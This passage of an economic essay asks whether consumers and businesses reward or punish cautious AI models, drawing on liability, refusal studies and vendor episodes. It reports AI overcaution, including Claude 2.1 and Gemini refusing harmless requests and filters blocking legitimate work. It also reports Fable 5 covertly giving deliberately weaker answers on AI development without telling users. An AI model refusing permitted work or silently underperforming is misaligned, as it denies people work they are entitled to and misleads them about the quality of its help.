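Most of this pressure is too recent to explain why businesses moved to Anthropic. According to Menlo, Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI by mid-2025, half a year before the ISO exclusions became available and more than a year before the OCC published its framework. Companies already knew errors could be expensive, but liability can explain the shift only if they were worried about it before most of these rules and exclusions existed.

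A better test would be to see whether regulated industries favoured Anthropic more than other industries did. Public data can't show this.

| Sector | Share of businesses that pay for AI | Leading vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Finance and insurance | Close behind the information sector, which leads | No public figure |
| Health care and social assistance | Below manufacturing and retail | No public figure |
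| Law | Not listed separately | No public figure |
| Government | Not covered | No public figure |

The adoption rankings come from Ramp's data, which the St. Louis Fed republishes. Finance and health care both face heavy liability, but finance ranks near the top and health care much lower, so something other than liability must account for much of the difference. The figures also don't show whether a hospital that pays for AI uses it to advise patients or to write job advertisements. Ramp publishes adoption by industry and by vendor, so it could presumably show which vendors each industry uses. But even if banks favoured Claude, they employ many programmers and might have chosen it to write code rather than for its caution.

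The indirect evidence is mixed. The largest American banks helped Anthropic design its new safeguards, so they evidently take Claude seriously. But they may buy just as much from OpenAI, which received most of the spending by very large companies in Andreessen Horowitz's January 2026 survey. Federal purchases have been a poor guide to agencies' preferences since President Trump's order against Anthropic.

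The questions reviewers ask before a purchase are better documented, at least for banks. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may record what an AI system is for, which data and systems it can reach, what actions it can take, and when a person must review its work or suspend the system. The bank may also consider how the vendor stores and deletes data, whether anyone could reverse a bad decision, and how to watch for rare events that could do serious harm. Insurers that cover employment disputes also want evidence of controls against bias, according to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*.

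Most of these questions are about how the bank set up the system, not which model it bought. A bank that gives a cautious model access to every account could have worse answers than one that tightly restricts a more permissive model. The main exception is rare, serious errors, since a bank could show its examiners that its model makes fewer of them. But the bank would need proof, and few buyers can run 235,000 test requests. A vendor could run them once and share the results with all its customers, which would make its model's caution easier to sell.

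### Buying the safeguards separately

Companies can also make a permissive model safer themselves. Suppose that, as the bank's support bot, A makes one harmful error in 10,000 requests and B makes two. The bank could use B with a filter, a separate program that checks each answer before the customer sees it. If the filter stops half of B's harmful errors, B becomes as safe as A. If the filter also wrongly blocks 50 good answers in 10,000, the bank loses $75, and at a fifth of a cent per request the filter itself costs $20. The total is $95 per 10,000 requests, compared with $225 for A's extra refusals.

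The bank should then never buy A. If an error costs it less than $95, it should use B alone, and if an error costs more, it should add the filter. Liability can also raise the value of caution without raising what a vendor can charge for it. However large L became, the bank would pay no more than $95 per 10,000 requests, or just under a cent each, for a better model that avoided the extra error without refusing anything more, because it could get the same protection from the filter.

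Human review has a similar effect. If a reviewer catches 90% of the errors made by either model, the gap between them shrinks from one error in 10,000 requests to one in 100,000, and the bank's break-even loss rises from $225 to $2,250. But at 50 cents per answer, review would cost $5,000 per 10,000 requests, so a bank would probably reserve it for decisions such as refusing a loan. Reviewers who almost never see an error may also stop looking carefully.

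Restricting an agent's permissions through the platform that runs it is cheaper than relying on the model's caution. An agent without permission to delete records can't delete them, however reckless the model is. This gives permissive models a practical advantage, because customers can add restrictions to them but can't remove Anthropic's restrictions from Claude.

This weakens the case for a cautious model more for some errors than for others. A filter that compared the Air Canada chatbot's answers with the airline's own web pages could have caught the false refund policy. A filter would be much less useful against an agent like the one in Gray Swan's test that deleted another team's file, because deleting files was part of the agent's job and only the circumstances made the deletion harmful. The model or a person watching it has to judge those circumstances.

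Safeguards also take staff to build and maintain. A large bank can spread that expense over millions of requests, but a six-lawyer firm with no engineers can't. Built-in caution should therefore be worth most per request to small companies with heavy liability. Those companies also buy few tokens, so a vendor that served them well might win their loyalty but make little money from them.

### Harm that the buyer doesn't pay for

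In the formula, L is only what the buyer loses. If an error costs a bank $100 and its customer $10,000, a bank with a break-even loss of $225 should still choose B. A would save the bank and its customer a combined $10,100 for every $225 of extra refusals. The bank would choose A only if a court or regulator made it pay at least $125 of the customer's loss.

Air Canada's case shows how legal liability can change a company's incentive to buy a careful chatbot. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for the flights and told the tribunal that they would not have flown at the last minute had they known they would have to pay full fare, so the chatbot's mistake had sold tickets. If the tribunal had accepted that Air Canada was not responsible for its chatbot, the error would have made the airline money, apart from any damage to its reputation, and the airline would have had little financial reason to pay for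 a more careful chatbot. Instead, the tribunal ordered a refund, which shifted the passenger's loss to the airline.

Victims can't always bring a claim as Moffatt did. Moffatt knew which company had misled them and had a screenshot to prove it. If a criminal uses a model to steal someone's data, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone whose account the criminal used. A company whose employee misuses a model may therefore face no claim, so liability gives it little reason to prefer a model that would have refused.

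Liability also loses its effect when the harm is very large, because a company can't pay out more than it has. A startup with $2 million in assets and no insurance can lose at most $2 million, however many people its agent injures. It has no financial reason to pay for a safer model to avoid damages above that amount.

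## How consumers and businesses differ in their response to caution

Consumers should value caution less than banks and hospitals do, because few private users face the kind of liability that gives those institutions a reason to pay for it. Consumers' complaints about overcautious chatbots seem to confirm this, but a user who complains and keeps paying costs the vendor very little. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), a study of people's attachment to one AI model, draws on the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between voice (complaining) and exit (leaving). The cost of safety to a vendor depends mainly on users who leave and people who never sign up, and both are much harder to observe than complaints.

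### Refusals by Claude and Gemini

Anthropic released Claude 2.1 in November 2023, and users soon complained that it turned down harmless requests. In one example Anthropic later published, the model declined on ethical grounds to help with a science fiction novel. Anthropic built tests from cases that customers and users had sent in, and used them to improve the Claude 3 models, released in March 2024. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) reports that false refusals on a set of about 200 harmless prompts fell from 35.1% with Claude 2.1 to 9% with Claude 3 Opus. The prompts were designed to sound dangerous, so ordinary users would have seen far lower refusal rates.

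No public figures show how many people stopped using Claude because of its refusals. Menlo estimates that Anthropic's share of the business market doubled between 2023 and 2024. Fewer refusals may have contributed, but the new models also improved in other ways. For example, Claude 3 Opus answered almost twice as many obscure factual questions correctly as Claude 2.1.

In February 2024, Google switched off the Gemini app's ability to make pictures of people, three weeks after launching it. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, explained that Google had tuned the feature to show people of many ethnicities but had not allowed for requests where this made no sense, such as historical scenes. The model had also become "way more cautious than we intended" and refused some harmless prompts. Switching the feature off meant refusing every request for a picture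 of a person, which suggests that Google feared embarrassing pictures more than it feared annoying users with refusals. It began restoring the feature that August, starting with paying users.

Google published no figures on cancellations, but any lasting damage was probably small, because Gemini later became one of the most popular chatbots in the United States.

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 599 American adults that may help explain why refusals annoy people without driving them away. Each participant saw 18 answers. Some were right, some were wrong, and for most participants a few were refusals. Participants rated their satisfaction with a bare refusal at about 1.2 out of 5, lower than with a wrong answer, even though they recognised that the wrong answers were less accurate than the right ones. But refusals didn't make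 them less satisfied with the other answers. Average satisfaction was 3.21 when two of the 18 answers were refusals with a short explanation, and 3.38 when none were.

The participants also rated the system's answers as no more accurate when it sometimes refused than when it never did. A company that keeps error records could discover that a model that declines more is right more often, but most private users have no such records.

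The experiment probably makes refusals look worse than they would to a business, because wrong answers had no consequences for the participants. It also tested refusals for lack of knowledge, not refusals to prevent harm. A separate user study, *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), found that flat refusals drew the most negative reactions and partial help drew the least negative. A vendor can therefore make caution less irritating, for instance by explaining how a poison works in general terms without giving the recipe.

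### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, with GPT-5. Consumers lost access to the old models as soon as their accounts received GPT-5 (Willison, 2025). Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes from someone who said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Within a week, OpenAI had restored the model for paying users.

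Many of the protesters were defending GPT-4o, a less cautious model than GPT-5. OpenAI had had to correct GPT-4o's flattery that April, and it presented GPT-5 as less likely to encourage unhealthy emotional reliance. In September, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. This made the product more cautious but less predictable.

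But the campaign was also about predictability. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), which examined 1,482 posts, found people who had adapted their work to GPT-4o and resented losing it without warning. One called the loss "a huge blow to business." Consumers can want a model to stay the same as much as companies do.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* reports that some users announced they had cancelled, but gives no number. The best evidence of how many cared enough to act came months after the model's return, when OpenAI (2026) announced in January that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT on February 13.

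If that meant 0.1% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, about 800,000 people were still choosing it. The percentage probably understates its popularity among people who could choose it, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying users. If one user in 20 paid, about 2% of paying users chose it on a given day. Had all 800,000 cancelled a $20 monthly subscription, OpenAI would have lost about $190 million a year. That is a lot of money from such a small share of users, but it is close to an upper limit, since most of them probably stayed.

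OpenAI gave businesses longer access to older models than it gave consumers. It kept GPT-4o available through the API when it retired the model from ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, companies and universities can also use older models for a limited period while they adapt. But Wu notes that four days after the retirement, OpenAI removed the API version that matched the latest GPT-4o in ChatGPT, leaving only an older version from November 2024.

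### OpenAI's plan for an adult ChatGPT

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotic content for adults. Two months earlier, according to Fortune (2025), he had cited a "sexbot avatar" as something that could bring in revenue but conflict with OpenAI's mission. OpenAI therefore seems to have believed that this kind of caution was costing it money.

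OpenAI delayed ChatGPT's erotic chat feature twice, at one point telling Axios that it had higher priorities, and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026 without ever launching it. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) relays the Financial Times' account of the opposition. OpenAI said it first wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). In September, the Brazilian article *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (Crítica, 2026) reported that the old restrictions were still in force and that there was no launch date.

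Nobody has shown that users left because of the broken promise. The investors' involvement is more informative, since they would have shared in any extra revenue and some evidently thought the revenue wasn't worth the trouble.

OpenAI has moved toward both less and more caution. In January it promised to reduce unnecessary refusals and "overly cautious or preachy responses" in ChatGPT. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* describes a stricter version, introduced in August, that OpenAI automatically gives to anyone it estimates to be under 18. Sorting users by age resembles Anthropic's vetting schemes for security firms, because both companies try to refuse only the people for whom a request is risky.

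### Why few consumers use Claude

Claude is a minor product among consumers. EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* forecast that 5.4% of American internet users would use it weekly in 2026, compared with 21.8% for Gemini and 30% for ChatGPT. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* attributes higher figures to the same forecaster, 27.4% for Gemini and 36.6% for ChatGPT, perhaps because they measure something other than weekly use. On either set of figures, ChatGPT's forecast share is between five and seven times Claude's. But Anthropic is ahead among the businesses in Ramp's data.

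People who tried Claude have become happier with it, so this contrast is doubtful evidence that consumers dislike caution and businesses like it. If refusals were keeping consumers away, those people should be unhappy. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, analysed 668,063 Reddit posts about AI products. Between late 2023, when Claude 2.1 came out, and late 2025, the share of negative posts about Anthropic fell from 49% to 27%, and the share of positive ones rose from about 20% to 35%. The share of negative posts about OpenAI rose from 27% to 46% over three years in which ChatGPT gained hundreds of millions of users.

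Complaints are evidently a poor guide to how many people use a chatbot, but Reddit is an imperfect sample. Much of the praise for Anthropic was about Claude Code, and people who stopped using Claude after a few refusals may never have posted about it.

Other explanations are stronger. EMARKETER points out that Anthropic has declined to offer image generators, AI browsers or shopping tools, and has focused on enterprises. Google can put Gemini in front of everyone who uses Android phones or its search engine. Claude also has a free version, but Anthropic sells no advertising to make up for the computing power that free users consume, which it could have sold to companies.

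ChatGPT also had the advantage of arriving first, and here caution may have mattered. Anthropic delayed the first Claude by about six months for safety reasons, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in the meantime. If Claude had come out first, it might have become the chatbot that people tell their friends about. In that case, the delay lost Anthropic far more consumers than Claude's refusals did. But nobody can know, because a small company without Google's or Microsoft's money might have struggled to serve so many free users.

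### Downloads after the Pentagon dispute

In early 2026, consumers rewarded Anthropic for refusing to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of Claude, and the Claude app rose to first place in Apple's US App Store. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, provides figures from the research firm Sensor Tower.

| Measure in the United States | Change |
|---|---|
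| Claude downloads | +37% on February 27, then +51% on February 28 |
| Claude subscription revenue in the app | +28%, then +25% on the same days |
| Claude daily users | +12% on February 27, +5% and +8% on the next two days |
| ChatGPT uninstalls | +295% on February 28 |
| ChatGPT daily users | −13% on February 28, −5% on March 1 |

Downloads of Claude doubled in two days, and subscription revenue rose by 60%. On March 2, Americans downloaded Claude more often than ChatGPT for the first time. O'Brien and Toropin report that more than a million people a day were signing up for Claude that week, and that it was the top AI app in over 20 countries.

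Some users left ChatGPT, but too few to hurt it much. Its daily American users fell 2% from the previous week, partly because people use it less at weekends. Its mobile audience was 60 times larger than Claude's, so if 1% of ChatGPT's mobile users had moved to Claude, Claude's mobile audience would have grown by 60%. A protest that barely affected OpenAI's consumer business could therefore transform Anthropic's.

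The dispute does not account for all of Claude's rise. Claude ranked 124th on January 28 and had climbed into the twenties by February 22, before the dispute peaked. Anthropic told reporters that free users had grown by more than 60% since January and that paid subscriptions had more than doubled that year, according to Tech Digest, but much of this growth must also have come before the last weekend of February. Sensor Tower's figures end on March 3, so they can't show how many new users stayed. EMARKETER published its modest forecast after the surge, although it may have prepared the numbers earlier.

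These users were rewarding the vendor's conduct. Claude was no more cautious in March than in January, and Anthropic's refusal restricted the Pentagon's use of the model but not theirs. People may admire a company's limits and still be irritated when a chatbot refuses to write a murder scene.

### Character.AI and harm to children

Consumers can also punish companies for a lack of caution. Character.AI let people talk to invented characters, and many of its users were teenagers. In October 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself sued the company, and other families followed. A year later Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

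In January 2026, Character.AI and its co-defendant Google, which had hired Character.AI's founders in 2024, agreed to settle with several of the families. The companies did not disclose the terms, so outsiders can't tell how much the lawsuits cost.

Character.AI probably lost business as well, because its ban on open-ended chats must have driven many teenagers away. The company introduced the ban under pressure from the lawsuits. Safeguards built in from the start would have been cheaper than losing established users later, even if the ban hurt the company more than the lawsuits did, as a critic of caution could argue.

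When a company's support bot misleads a customer, the customer normally sues that company, as Jake Moffatt sued Air Canada. A vendor that sells directly to consumers can expect to be sued itself, as Character.AI was by grieving parents. For products that attract vulnerable users, some precautions may well save the vendor more than they cost in the consumer market too.

### Businesses complain about refusals too

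Developers and researchers objected when Anthropic tightened Claude Opus 4.7's safeguards in spring 2026. SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* reports that the updated filter blocked harmless requests and slowed their work.

They were angrier about a restriction they couldn't see. When Anthropic released Fable 5 that June, the model limited its help with developing advanced AI systems and didn't tell the user. A customer could have received a deliberately weaker answer and taken it for the model's best. Anthropic apologised, telling Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff." It said it would now visibly send flagged requests to the older Opus 4.8, and that the API would return a reason. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals altogether.

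Anthropic hid the restriction because attackers can probe a safeguard more easily when they see what triggers it. A visible safeguard therefore has to be harder to fool, and Anthropic warned that making this one visible could mean more false refusals at first. Its customers were in effect accepting more caution in exchange for predictability.

Professional writers have had similar trouble. An Android Authority writer found that Claude Sonnet 5 objected to a fictional scenario once and went along with it another time, and concluded that "the inconsistency is the real problem." David Heinemeier Hansson, a software entrepreneur, complained that Claude had refused to translate ordinary political commentary, though he admitted that another attempt might succeed. A publisher that sent Claude hundreds of crime novels to translate would regularly encounter both refusals and inconsistent responses.

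Businesses don't always leave when they complain, either. In April 2026, heavy users of Claude Code were furious about its declining quality, which had nothing to do with refusals. According to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), a senior director at the chipmaker AMD wrote that Claude could not "be trusted to perform complex engineering." Fortune (2026) reports that several users said they had cancelled their subscriptions. Anthropic said it had changed how much reasoning Claude Code did by default. Yet Anthropic's adoption rate in Ramp's data rose that month. The rate doesn't capture partial cancellations, because a company that cancels half its seats still counts as a customer, but more companies joined than left entirely.

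### What matters more than the type of customer

Four features predict a customer's response to caution better than whether the customer is a consumer or an enterprise: who bears the loss from an error, whether the person who pays is also the user, how often legitimate requests resemble misuse, and how easily the customer can switch. A bank and a security-testing firm, for example, are both enterprises but want nearly opposite things from a model. The first and third features correspond to the loss per error and the extra refusals in the break-even formula. The ratings below are based on judgement rather than measurement.

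| Customer | Who bears the loss | Is the payer the user? | Legitimate requests that resemble misuse | Ease of switching | Likely response to a more cautious model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime novelist with a subscription | The novelist, and it is usually small | Yes | Many | Easy | Complains, and may leave |
| Parent paying for a teenager's chatbot | The child and the family | No | Some | Easy for the parent | Welcomes it |
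| Bank with a customer support bot | The bank and its customers | No | Few | Hard | Pays for it if it prevents errors |
| Security-testing firm | The firm and its clients | Mostly, since its staff use the model | Very many | Moderate | Leaves unless it can get vetted access |
| Software startup with coding agents | The startup and its customers | Mostly, since developers influence the choice | Few | Moderate | Pays for restraint but dislikes interruptions |

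On these features, the parent and the novelist have less in common with each other than the parent has with the bank or the novelist has with the security firm.

Refusals mostly annoy the user, so it matters whether the user is also the buyer. A parent who pays for a chatbot rarely sees it decline to discuss a diet with a 14-year-old, but would probably find out if its diet advice did harm. A bank's managers likewise see complaints and compensation claims but few of the conversations. Such buyers should find caution attractive, provided users can't get round it. If a teenager opens a free chatbot from another company, or an employee pastes a document into a personal account, the buyer gets less protection than they paid for.

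The easier it is to switch models, the sooner a customer's opinion affects sales. A chatbot user can install a rival app in a minute, and Claude now lets newcomers import what another chatbot remembers about them. Easy switching helped Anthropic in March, but the company could lose the same people just as easily. Most companies that replaced a model in a live system needed weeks of engineering work, so businesses may put up with false refusals for months before leaving. Attachment to a particular model can also delay consumers from leaving. GPT-4o's admirers could easily have left ChatGPT, but no other company sold GPT-4o.

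Price and ability can outweigh all four features in the table, as SpaceXAI's growth among businesses suggests. Two banks may also disagree about how much an embarrassing answer would harm them.

Vendors could use records they already keep to test whether consumers and businesses respond differently to caution. After making a filter stricter, Anthropic or OpenAI could compare cancellations among accounts whose harmless requests it often blocked with cancellations among accounts it rarely blocked, separately for private subscribers and companies. If blocked novelists and blocked security firms left at similar rates, while parents and banks stayed, the difference between consumers and businesses would explain little. If companies stayed however often the filter blocked them, that difference would matter more, although the vendor would still have to check whether they were content or simply hadn't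 finished moving to another model.
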